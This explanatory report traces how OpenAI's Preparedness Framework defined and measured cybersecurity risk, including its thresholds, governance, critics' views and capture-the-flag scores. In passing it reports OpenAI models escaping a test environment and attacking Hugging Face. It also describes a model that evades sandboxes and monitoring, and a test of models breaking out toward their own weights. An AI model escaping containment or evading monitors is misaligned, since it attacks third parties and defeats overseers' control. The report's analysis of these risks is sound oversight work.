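# The cybersecurity category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2025

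## What is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and what does it mean by cybersecurity risk?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding whether an AI model is capable enough of causing mass harm to need special protections. OpenAI tests its most advanced models in a few dangerous fields and compares the results with capability levels it set in advance. If a model reaches one of the upper levels, OpenAI must add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025.

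Cybersecurity has been a category since the beta version of the framework, which had three other "Tracked Risk Categories": weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and sustain itself without people. OpenAI rated each category low, medium, high or critical. Version 2 has three "Tracked Categories", which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and it keeps only the high and critical levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. High capabilities require safeguards before release, and Critical capabilities also require them during development. Reaching one of these levels in a single category, such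 as cybersecurity, is enough to trigger the requirements.

The Preparedness Framework began as a voluntary company policy. In the beta, OpenAI presented it as one way of meeting its July 2023 commitments on safety, security and trust. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its entry in the AGORA catalogue of AI governance documents, classes it as enacted by a private company. OpenAI therefore writes the thresholds, judges whether a model has met them, and can change them. In Version 2, OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

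In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to the Preparedness Framework written for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says that it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond legal requirements. The new document has three tiers for "cyber offense", and the upper two reuse the High and Critical definitions from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, in places word for word.

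### Who decides

In the beta, a Preparedness team ran the tests, watched for misuse and sent a monthly report to management, the board of directors and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of staff from across the company. The SAG weighed the evidence, and its chair forwarded each case with draft next steps. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designated, then decided what to do. The board received the documents automatically and could reverse the decision or order a different course.

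Version 2 keeps that order and adds two reports. The SAG receives test results in a Capabilities Report and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could occur and how well the planned protections would work. The SAG then recommends for or against deployment. Leadership still makes the final decision, and OpenAI lists "accepting any residual risks" among leadership's tasks.

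The SAG only advises, so it could put an objection to a launch on record but could not stop the launch. Both versions of the framework state, in nearly the same words, that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation because the SAG cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

OpenAI included a hypothetical cybersecurity case in the beta framework to show how decisions would be made. Testers discover a much more effective prompting technique, and revised projections put a model still in training at Critical within six months. The Preparedness team requests a fast-track review. The SAG agrees with the evidence, the CEO agrees with the SAG, and training stops until protections bring the rating back down to High. An outside audit then confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors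 can be found". Because everyone agrees, the example doesn't show how the process would handle the case of most interest, in which the SAG recommends stopping and the CEO decides to continue. Only the board could then overrule the CEO.

By 2025 that job had passed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which version 2 names as the overseer. OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit that it had announced the committee in May 2024. Fortune (2025) described it that November as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the authority to halt releases. The Delaware attorney general's review of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, completed in October 2025, also addressed the committee's powers. Under the terms published in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the committee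 stays with OpenAI's nonprofit rather than moving to the public benefit corporation. It can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so on paper it could block a model whose cybersecurity rating is below High.

In August 2026, press reports and OpenAI disagreed about whether the team that runs the tests still existed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. This came weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied the report, both to TNW and in a reply added to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for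 biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to one executive, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, the testing work continues.

### How much harm counts

The beta version of the framework covered "catastrophic risk", which OpenAI defined as any risk that could kill or severely harm "many individuals" or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition explicitly included existential risk, the possibility that humanity does not survive. Version 2 instead covers "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

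Version 2 kept the same money figure, changed the number of people harmed from "many" to the more definite "thousands", and dropped the mention of existential risk from the definition. OpenAI acknowledged that this is a high bar and said that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. The legal companion of 2026 sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in losses would meet that bar but fall far short of severe harm as version 2 defines it.

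Ordinary phishing, in which a criminal sends a fake message to trick someone into giving up a password or a payment, falls far below the threshold in either version. If each successful fraud cost its victim $10,000, it would take twenty million of them to reach $200 billion.

Version 2 has five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track, and severity is only one of them. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, tests must be able to measure it, and the threat must be severe in the sense just given. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools of about 2021, before frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not apply these criteria to phishing, but phishing fairly clearly fails the last two. Criminals were sending convincing fake invoices long before 2021, and a bank can often freeze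 a payment or a company reset a password before the damage spreads.

OpenAI's definition of "net new" includes outcomes that could not previously be achieved at a given scale, by a given attacker or at a given cost. Even a familiar crime could meet that criterion if AI made it cheap enough to commit against a whole country at once, although it would still have to meet the other four.

In the beta, OpenAI also placed tests of deception and social engineering (manipulating people in order to get into systems) under the persuasion category. One sample test was whether a model could write a phishing email that got employees to enter their login details on a fake site. Version 2 removed persuasion from the framework, which left those tests without a category. Social engineering now appears mainly as a possible step in a larger attack. It is mentioned in the definition of long-range autonomy, the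 ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track.

### What falls under cybersecurity

In the beta, the category was defined entirely in terms of attacks. It covered risks from using a model for "cyber-exploitation to disrupt confidentiality, integrity, and/or availability of computer systems". These three properties are the standard way to classify what can go wrong with a computer. Stealing a copy of a hospital's medical records breaches confidentiality, secretly altering them breaches integrity, and locking the hospital out of them until it pays a ransom takes away availability.

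Version 2 describes a model's ability to help develop tools and execute operations "for cyberdefense and cyberoffense". The change is partly one of tone, since OpenAI was by then stressing the benefits of the same capabilities, but the new wording also describes security work more accurately. A security engineer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both start by looking for it. A test of that skill measures what a model can do but doesn't show who will use it, so in version 2 OpenAI rates the capability and judges the safeguards separately.

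The later version also treats the model itself as a possible attacker. OpenAI warns that a model that can act on its own for long periods and get past the company's sandboxes (sealed environments for running software) and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Under model autonomy, the beta included a related test of whether a model could break through the defenses around its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

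Both versions use the security terms *vulnerability* and *exploit*. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner never intended, and an exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw. In the beta, OpenAI left the discovery of vulnerabilities out of the lowest level because it reasoned that the harm lies in building an exploit and using it against a target.

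A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to prepare. The word also applies to an exploit that uses such a flaw. No fix is available for a zero-day, but attackers also do a great deal of damage with older, published flaws because many owners are slow to install the fix.

A *hardened target* is a system with strong, maintained defenses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) uses the plainer phrase "well-protected systems". The beta's example of a valuable exploit against a hardened target is a "zero-click" attack on an iPhone, which works without the owner tapping anything. Both versions of the framework use the word "hardened" in their upper levels, but neither includes a way to measure hardness, so experts could disagree about whether a given corporate network qualifies.

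An attack seldom ends with the first machine. The intruder may break into a receptionist's laptop when the valuable data is on a server elsewhere in the building. *Lateral movement* means getting from one machine to another, usually by collecting passwords and permissions while trying to avoid detection.

Testers often measure these skills with a *capture-the-flag* (CTF) exercise. They prepare a system with a deliberate weakness and hide a string of text, the flag, inside it. Whoever produces the string has solved the challenge, which makes scoring easy. However, the solver knows there is a way in, unlike an attacker on a live network.

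OpenAI reports such scores in a *system card*, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests, capability levels and safeguards. Under version 2, the company promises to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model, with any redactions it thinks necessary. For a model above High, it must also describe the safeguards. The cards can change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a log of revisions, one of which corrects health-test scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation. Outsiders depend heavily on these cards because the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports are written for the SAG.

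### Timeline

- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the beta, with cybersecurity as one of four tracked categories.
- **15 April 2025:** OpenAI publishes version 2, with new definitions of High and Critical for cybersecurity.
- **November 2025:** GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise, against 27% for GPT-5 in August, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).
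- **10 December 2025:** Axios reports OpenAI's statement that it is planning as though each new model could reach High.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI deploys the first model that it treats as High in cybersecurity.
- **7 August 2026:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company says that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra, an unreleased model.
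- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI announces that it will revise the framework, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
- **1 September 2026:** OpenAI designates Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating.
- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) alongside it.

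## What did "High" mean for cybersecurity in December 2023?

In the beta, a model was rated High in cybersecurity if it could find a way into a well-defended computer system without a person's help and write code proving that the way in worked, or if it could carry out a complete attack on such a system without further help after a person had given it a detailed plan. OpenAI had committed not to release a model that was still at High once its safety measures were in place.

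OpenAI defined "High" in a one-page table with a row for each of the four levels and a column of reasons. The reasons matter as much as the definitions, because the two aren't always consistent.

### Low and Medium

A model stayed at Low if it gave attackers no meaningful help beyond non-programming tasks, such as translating text, analyzing data or picking out the useful parts of confidential documents. It also had to be unable to meaningfully carry out the elements of an attack. OpenAI's examples of those elements included turning a known exploit into an attack, "black-box exploitation" (breaking into a system without seeing its inner workings) and moving through a hardened network toward a goal.

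OpenAI conceded that non-programming work is "a sizable bottleneck" for attackers. For example, a chatbot can help a gang that has stolen a hundred thousand emails in a language none of its members can read. OpenAI still rated such help Low because the skills are not very specialized. Many people with good English and a general grasp of politics or technology can summarize an email.

A model reached Medium by making attackers faster at key tasks, and OpenAI suggested a threshold of more than twofold time savings. The tasks included several from the Low entry, along with staying undetected, reacting to a target's defenses and identifying valuable information. OpenAI reasoned that the skill of carrying out cyberattacks is scarce and mostly learned by experience, so a model that replaced or sped up a professional would make attacks better or more numerous. It also counted the gains of less skilled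 groups using known methods, citing Russian disinformation groups that buy their capabilities or rely on phishing.

The twofold figure is the only number in the cybersecurity table, and OpenAI gave it only as an example, introducing it with "e.g." OpenAI didn't specify whether a model had to reach it on one task or all of them, or whether the person saving time was an expert or a beginner.

The entries for Low and Medium also leave a gap in one place and overlap in another. A model that cuts the time needed to write an attack by a third is too useful for Low, since it helps with programming, but falls short of the twofold figure for Medium. Sorting through stolen files appears in both entries, under Low as the "distillation of confidential information" and under Medium as the "identification of valuable information". If a model made that job three times faster and did nothing else, a rater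 could defend either level.

### The two routes to High

At High, OpenAI switched from measuring how much a model helps people to measuring what it can do without them. The first route to High required a "tool-augmented" model to find high-value exploits against hardened targets and write a proof of concept for them "without human intervention". Tool-augmented means that the model has access to ordinary software such as a command line. A proof of concept is code that shows an exploit works, for instance by making the target machine open a harmless program, but it is some way short of a finished weapon. The model could use new techniques but didn't have to.

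That definition is demanding because it requires both a hardened target and no human intervention. Breaking into a neglected home router would not qualify, nor would breaking into a well-maintained one if an engineer had to repair the model's code along the way.

OpenAI set the threshold there for an economic reason. Weak exploits are already cheap and easy to find on the market, so a criminal who can buy a way into an outdated web server gains little from a model that finds another. High-value exploits, like the zero-click iPhone attack, are scarce but easy to use. A model that produced them would remove that scarcity and let attackers of many skill levels use exploits they could never have written.

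This is a sensible way to decide which exploits matter, but it is based only on how scarce each one is. OpenAI's reasoning did not cover the effects of a model producing weak exploits in bulk, faster than any market had ever supplied them.

Under the second route, the model had to carry out an entire cyber operation on its own after a person gave it "a detailed strategy". OpenAI expected this to "dramatically accelerate the quality or quantity of professional cyberattacks".

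The second route required operations "involving the above tasks", and it isn't clear which tasks OpenAI meant. The phrase comes straight after the first route, so the natural reading is that the operation must include developing a high-value exploit against a hardened target. But a model that could do that would nearly always qualify by the first route already, so the second would add almost nothing. The phrase could instead refer to the key tasks listed one row up, under Medium, such as moving between machines and avoiding detection. That reading gives the second route a purpose, but it also makes High much easier to reach, because a model could qualify by running a routine intrusion, with old exploits, against a company with poor defenses.

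### Placing three imaginary models

Suppose an experienced penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their own systems, needs ten hours to turn a known exploit into a working attack, and five hours with model A. OpenAI's example for Medium was a speedup of more than twofold, and this one is exactly twofold, but because the number was only an example, a rater would almost certainly choose Medium. If model A improved until the job took twenty minutes, it would still be at Medium, because speed alone did not qualify a model for High while the tester was still doing part of the work.

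If model B is given a fully updated phone and develops a working exploit for it without further help, it reaches High by the first route. An exploit for a ten-year-old printer would not count. To reach Critical through its exploits, model B would have to be able to do this across all software.

A person writes a plan for model C to enter a company's network through a certain employee's account, find the payroll server, copy the records and leave without setting off an alarm, and model C carries it out alone. Under the looser reading of "the above tasks", model C is at High, even though it never wrote an exploit. Under the stricter reading, it is at High only if the network was hardened and the job required a high-value exploit. If model C had to go back to the person whenever it met an obstacle, it would be at Medium at most. If it could devise and carry out a new plan against a hardened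 company, given only the goal "get the payroll records", it would be at Critical.

Model C, an agent that takes a written plan and carries it out, is the hardest of the three to classify. Companies were trying to build this kind of system for legitimate work.

### Why finding a flaw did not count

A model could be good at finding vulnerabilities and still be rated Low, because OpenAI attributed the harm to the steps after discovery.

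Suppose, for example, that a model reads the source code of a popular program and reports that an overlong file name makes it crash. An attacker still has to turn the crash into control of the machine, get past the system's protections, and deliver the file to a victim. The program's maintainers only have to limit the length of the file name, so the report may well be worth more to them than to the attacker. Discovery reappears at High, where a model must both "identify and develop" its exploits, so OpenAI counted it only as part of a longer process.

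The argument depends on the later steps being the hard ones, and for some attackers they aren't. A skilled team that can already write exploits may spend most of its time looking for flaws to exploit. OpenAI also left discovery off Medium's list of key tasks, except where black-box exploitation involves it. A model that tripled the number of flaws such a team found would therefore not clearly rate above Low.

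Marinelli (2025), in *Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, made a related objection. Marinelli thought the distinctions between the levels matched real threats, but observed that research and practice in the field both centre on finding vulnerabilities. Because teams of AI agents were already finding and exploiting flaws together, Marinelli suggested that the framework might be out of step with what developers were doing, especially if some of that use would already count as High. Marinelli raises that last point only as a possibility, and doesn't show an agent beating a hardened target unaided, which the first route required. The mismatch over discovery is still real, and it also appears in OpenAI's own sample tests, one of which counts bugs.

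### The specimen scorecard

OpenAI planned to keep a Scorecard with two ratings for each category. The pre-mitigation rating was for the most dangerous version of a model that OpenAI knew how to make without safeguards, including versions trained further for a particular kind of misuse. The post-mitigation rating came from running the same tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests as often as necessary, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

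The beta has a filled-in specimen of this Scorecard. Cybersecurity is Low in both columns, while persuasion and model autonomy start at Medium and fall to Low. OpenAI labeled it an illustrative template that did not reflect real evaluations. To show what might lie behind the cybersecurity rating, it added four sample results:

- On difficult multiple-choice questions adapted from penetration testers' reports, the model scores significantly below people, "X% vs Y%".
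- Security professionals look for bugs in misconfigured web servers that an attacker could knock offline. With GPT's help they find less than X% more.
- The model is worse than commercial tools at recovering the meaning and variable names of code that someone has deliberately scrambled, again "X% vs Y%".
- Players in a capture-the-flag exercise raise their scores by less than X% when they use a version of ChatGPT that can run commands on the target machine.

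The letters are OpenAI's own placeholders. Nobody could use these tests to rate a model, because the beta doesn't give the score at which a model would stop being Low. The second test also measures skill at discovering flaws, which OpenAI had just excluded from the Low entry.

All four examples describe a Low model. None measures time saved, which Medium depends on, and none tests whether a model can attack a hardened target on its own, as the first route to High would require. If a model answered the multiple-choice questions correctly and unscrambled code better than any commercial tool, that would show it knew a lot about attacks, but not whether it could carry one out. The beta therefore defined High without giving even an example of a test for it.

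Twelve days before the beta came out, Mądry (2023) told a United States Senate forum on AI, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, that he wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios" to measurements and predictions based on data. The beta set out a plan for doing this in cybersecurity but contained no measurements yet. OpenAI called its estimates for the levels from Medium to Critical "speculative", said it would refine them as research progressed, and left the details of testing to the Scorecard, which it expected to update often.

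### What commentators made of it

The press mostly covered the decision-making. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) led with the board's new power and mentioned cybersecurity as one of the areas in which a model had to be safe before release. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* explained the four risk levels and repeated OpenAI's hypothetical example of a model on course to reach Critical.

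Writers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, read the thresholds more closely. On the day the beta appeared, Stein-Perlman (2023), in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework*, called it a good day for AI safety and expected to be happy with the finished version. A day later Stein-Perlman took back most of the praise after deciding that the thresholds for High and Critical were far too high in every category.

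The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the most detailed response, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (Mowshowitz, 2023), on 21 December. He was glad that the framework existed and found it better than he had expected, but "very vague" as a whole. He thought the cybersecurity thresholds were "in a relatively good state". He was much more critical of the biological and chemical thresholds, which he called a mess, and of persuasion, which he wanted OpenAI to quantify.

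The comparison is fair, since the cybersecurity table at least has a number and an example that a specialist would recognize. The charge of vagueness is also fair, because OpenAI did not define "hardened" or "high-value", and "the above tasks" can be read in two ways, which lead to different ratings. When Mowshowitz tried to use the scale himself, he presumed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, was at Medium, and he put GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, at about 2.1 on a scale where Low is 1 and Critical is 4. He may have been right, but nobody could have checked his guess against the beta, because it had no real scores or cut-offs.

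Another LessWrong writer, Akash, judged the document more favorably soon afterwards. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations* praised its clarity, graded levels and examples of specific tests, and asked for a lower High threshold only in model autonomy. Akash was mainly judging whether a busy policymaker could understand what OpenAI intended, and gave about 80% odds that such readers would find the beta much clearer than the equivalent policy from Anthropic, a rival AI company. This conflicts little with Mowshowitz's view, because two experts could find the policy easy to read and still disagree on a rating. The sample test that Akash quoted with approval was also biological and also had an X where the number should be.

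Mowshowitz had a specific worry about the height of the cybersecurity thresholds. He imagined a future GPT-5 that enabled a large number of people to carry out high-value exploits they could not have managed before. Each of them would need some ordinary skill and would have to keep helping the model, and defenders would have the same model. He asked GPT-4 whether it would be responsible to release it, and agreed with its answer that this wasn't obvious and called for caution at the very least.

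Under the beta's wording, the imagined GPT-5 would be at Medium, and OpenAI could release it. Its users have to keep stepping in, so it fails the "without human intervention" condition on both routes to High. Yet OpenAI said it worried about high-value exploits because a model able to make them "would unblock many and be usable by actors of many skill levels", which would also be true of the imagined GPT-5. The text supports Mowshowitz on this point, because OpenAI was worried about who could get scarce exploits but defined High by whether a model could make them alone, and a model can change who gets them long before it can do that.

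Mowshowitz also thought High was probably too high because it was so close to Critical. He said a model that met both of High's conditions would almost be at Critical already. That is true of whole operations, where the main difference is whether a person or the model devises the strategy. The two levels are even closer there than he suggested, because his summary of Critical referred to attacks on "all hardened targets", and OpenAI had not written "all". But the levels are far apart for exploits, since a proof of concept against one well-defended phone is far short of working exploits for all the software in the world.

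SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, later sent OpenAI an assessment of the framework. It called the capability thresholds "well-described" but wanted OpenAI to connect each one to an estimate of how likely harm was and how bad it would be. It also thought that the High and Critical thresholds were often much too high, and gave biological weapons as an example. The first criticism applies to cybersecurity, because OpenAI's reasons for the High threshold don't explain how an iPhone exploit, or even a hundred of them, would lead to the kind of catastrophe that the beta was meant to prevent. Without that explanation, it is hard to show that the threshold was too high or too low.

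OpenAI could have been more exact, as later policies from other companies show. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good threshold is clear, based on evidence and possible to apply, and that it should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain. The paper finds that the industry's thresholds are typically not based on specific threats, but its survey includes some that are more exact. In 2024 Magic, an AI company, set one threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost to a malicious expert of discovering new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's 2025 policy has a threshold for automated attacks on corporate networks, and its example of a protected network is one that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. A tester could build that network and see whether a model gets in, but would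 have to decide what OpenAI meant by a "hardened target" before testing a model against one.

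## How did OpenAI's models score on cybersecurity before the 2025 revision?

Between August 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published six system cards that rated seven models for cybersecurity under the beta framework. Six of the models were rated Low. Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks on the web, was the first to reach Medium.

These ratings are out of date. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in April 2025, and its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first to use version 2 of the framework. OpenAI has since assessed much stronger models at High. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models only began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025.

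### The capture-the-flag tests

The only cybersecurity evidence in the cards is capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. In a typical web challenge, the flag sits on a virtual machine running a flawed program, and the model has to exploit the flaw over the network to read the flag. In a cryptography challenge, the model may receive the flag in encrypted form and have to find a weakness in the encryption. OpenAI gave its models a command line in Kali Linux, an operating system with common hacking tools, and let them run commands, read the results and fix their mistakes. For OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), an in-house expert decided whether each challenge needed high-school, collegiate or professional skills.

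OpenAI changed its test set-up over time. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, covers 172 challenges, with ten attempts at each and up to thirty rounds of tool use per attempt. A month later, OpenAI raised the limits to twelve attempts and sixty rounds for o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained to reason at length before answering (*o1 System Card*). It kept those limits for the full o1, covered in a December card also titled *o1 System Card* (2024), and for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model (*o3-mini System Card*). For deep research and GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025), it ran each challenge sixteen times but still reported a twelve-attempt score.

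A model gets credit for a challenge if any of its attempts succeeds, which makes the scores much higher than single-attempt scores. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it within twelve attempts is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With web access, deep research solved 70% of the professional challenges within twelve attempts, but its success rate on single attempts was 29.6%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry in private than to one on a live network, where each failure might set off an alarm.

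| Model and system card | Level | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Attempts | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Aug 2024 | Low | 19% | 0% | 1% | 10 | Does not advance real-world exploitation enough for Medium |
| o1-preview, near-final version, Sept 2024 | Low | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% | 12 | Same |
| o1-preview, final version, Sept 2024 | Low | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% | 12 | Same |
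| o1-mini, Sept 2024 | Low | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% | 12 | Same |
| o1, Dec 2024 | Low | 46% | 13% | 13% | 12 | Same |
| o1-preview, restated Dec 2024 | Low | 50% | 25% | 16% | 12 | Same |
| o3-mini, Jan 2025 | Low | 61% | 21% | 21% | 12 | Same |
| Deep research, no web access, Feb 2025 | Medium | 82% | 55% | 47% | 12, from 16 runs | Advances real-world exploitation enough for Medium, but below the High threshold |
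| Deep research, with web access, Feb 2025 | Medium | 92% | 91% | 70% | 12, from 16 runs | Same as without web access |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | Low | 53% | 16% | 2% | 12, from 16 runs | Does not advance real-world exploitation enough for Medium |

The high-school challenges produced the most eye-catching scores, but OpenAI said in a footnote to the o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini results that it did not use that set in any risk evaluation. o1-preview and o1-mini did better on professional challenges than on collegiate ones. OpenAI explained that the professional set was much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions the two models found were shortcuts the contest organizers had not foreseen.

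The three rows for o1-preview show why the table shouldn't be read as a smooth trend. In September, OpenAI reported that the model had solved none of the collegiate challenges. In December, it reported 25% and said the new results differed "slightly" because of updated methodology, which it didn't explain. But the increase is large, at three times the gap between o1 and o3-mini in the same column.

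OpenAI also repaired some faulty challenges between system cards. It said these made up less than 10% of the set and gave the older models' scores "for reference only".

Deep research and GPT-4.5 offer the fairest comparison because OpenAI tested them in the same way and reported on them in the same week. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model at the time, but it was not built around long chains of reasoning. Deep research ran on an early version of the reasoning model o3. Even without web access, it scored 55% on collegiate challenges and 47% on professional ones, compared with 16% and 2% for GPT-4.5. Training a model to reason seems to have helped far more on these challenges than making it bigger.

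### Why deep research was Medium

OpenAI wrote that this was the first time it had rated a model Medium for cybersecurity. It based the rating on the two scores without web access, which were each more than double o3-mini's and passed its "medium indicator threshold". An indicator threshold is a test score, fixed in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a given risk level. When a model meets or nearly meets one, the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence further before deciding the rating.

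OpenAI did not publish the score thresholds for its ratings. It rated o1-preview Low with 25% on collegiate challenges, o3-mini Low with 21% on professional ones, and deep research Medium with 55% and 47% respectively. If it used the same thresholds throughout, the threshold for Medium was probably above 25% and no higher than 55% on collegiate challenges, and above 21% and no higher than 47% on professional ones.

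The threshold for High is harder to locate. Deep research fell short of it even though it solved 91% of the collegiate challenges with web access. Scores can't go much higher than that, so the collegiate set was of little further use for distinguishing a High model from a Medium one.

The scores with web access were also inflated. The challenges were public, and OpenAI found many attempts in which the model had found crucial steps, or the whole flag, in a published solution. When OpenAI removed the attempts that had found hints or answers online, the single-attempt success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on the collegiate challenges and from 29.6% to 17.7% on the professional ones. After that correction, OpenAI found no significant difference between deep research with and without web access.

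The Medium rating had little practical effect. The beta framework allowed OpenAI to release Medium models, and the company said it did not believe this one posed a significant risk to the public. It listed monitoring for serious cyber threats among its safeguards, but it had already introduced similar monitoring with o3-mini, which was rated Low. OpenAI's testing plans changed more. The company said it would collect more challenges, write some based on the known behavior of real attackers, and build an emulated network in which a model could attempt a complete operation.

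### Puzzles solved and hours saved

In the beta framework, OpenAI defined Medium by how much time a model saves a human attacker on key tasks, giving a more than twofold time saving as an example. The capture-the-flag tests involved no human attacker, and OpenAI reported no times. It justified each rating by how far the model advanced "real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities", a phrase that is not in the beta's definition.

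Two of the sample tests that OpenAI outlined in the beta framework measured how much better people did with a model's help, but none of the six cards reports a similar test for cybersecurity.

OpenAI did run such tests in biology. For GPT-4o, it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that would not refuse. It also gave six biologists access to o1-preview for a week and reported that all six found it sped up their searches. A similar trial with penetration testers, half of them working without the model, would have come much closer to measuring what the Medium definition described.

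A model can fail these puzzles and still save an attacker a lot of time. Suppose a job takes an expert ten hours, and a model can do the first eight hours' worth before it gets stuck. The model scores zero because it never finishes the job alone, but an expert who takes over from it needs only two hours to finish, which makes the job five times faster.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o often started with a reasonable strategy and corrected errors in its code, but failed to change course when the strategy didn't work, or missed a key insight. The o1 models had good ideas but sometimes carried them out badly. A competent person working with the model could fix many of these failures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw something similar on its own, more general tasks. OpenAI reported that o1-preview and o1-mini struggled with tools when they worked alone in a basic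 set-up, but did about as well as the best public model when METR had them advise other models.

A good score, by contrast, can overstate a model's ability to carry out a real attack. When OpenAI rated deep research, it acknowledged that capture-the-flag challenges "are not representative of how cyber operations are conducted". The solver gets one well-defined task and a hint, and risks little or nothing by failing. A real intruder may have to combine several flaws over a long period, evade defenses and work out which of many weaknesses is worth pursuing. The Medium definition included several tasks of this kind, such as moving between machines and staying undetected.

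If writing the exploit took one hour of a twenty-hour operation, a model that did it instantly would shorten the operation by only 5%. The model would count as Medium only if a twofold saving on a single task was enough, and OpenAI never specified whether it was.

The scores are better evidence of whether a model exceeded the Low level. A Low rating also required that a model be unable to meaningfully carry out the elements of an attack, and a challenge that requires a working exploit tests one of those elements directly. For the collegiate and professional sets, OpenAI chose challenges that needed at least two exploitation steps and that nobody could solve by copying a textbook example. Given twelve attempts at each challenge, o3-mini solved about a fifth of them, and OpenAI still rated it Low. That rating is defensible if "meaningfully" refers to attacks on real systems, because competition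 targets are deliberately vulnerable. On a stricter reading, o3-mini had already exceeded the Low level.

I think the most charitable interpretation is that OpenAI used the tests as a warning. A model that breaks into practice systems by itself probably also saves an expert some time, so a sudden rise in the score was a good reason for the Safety Advisory Group to look more closely. But the system cards don't report any measurement of time saved, for deep research or any other model, that the group could have checked next.

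Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, lists how long the first human team took to solve each one. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for AI safety, used it to test o1 and noted that these times ranged from under ten minutes to many hours. The times give a rough measure of how much human work a solved challenge represents, but they don't show how fast a person would be with a model's help.

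### How well the tests drew out the models' abilities

OpenAI had promised in the beta that its tests would include versions of its models with extra training for misuse. When the GPT-4o card came out, Stein-Perlman objected in a post, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, that he had seen no mention of such training in OpenAI's evaluations. The card does mention "custom training where relevant", and OpenAI used a specially trained version in the biology tests. But OpenAI doesn't describe a version trained to hack in any of the six cards, so the objection holds for cybersecurity.

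METR doubted that its own tests had shown everything the models could do. After testing o1-preview for about two weeks, it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because small changes to the surrounding software had improved performance so much. When METR tested an early version of o1, it estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model had used its tools incorrectly. METR's tasks covered more than cybersecurity, so that percentage doesn't apply directly to the capture-the-flag scores. But OpenAI's challenges also depended on tools, and a model can fail a challenge it could otherwise solve if it enters a command incorrectly.

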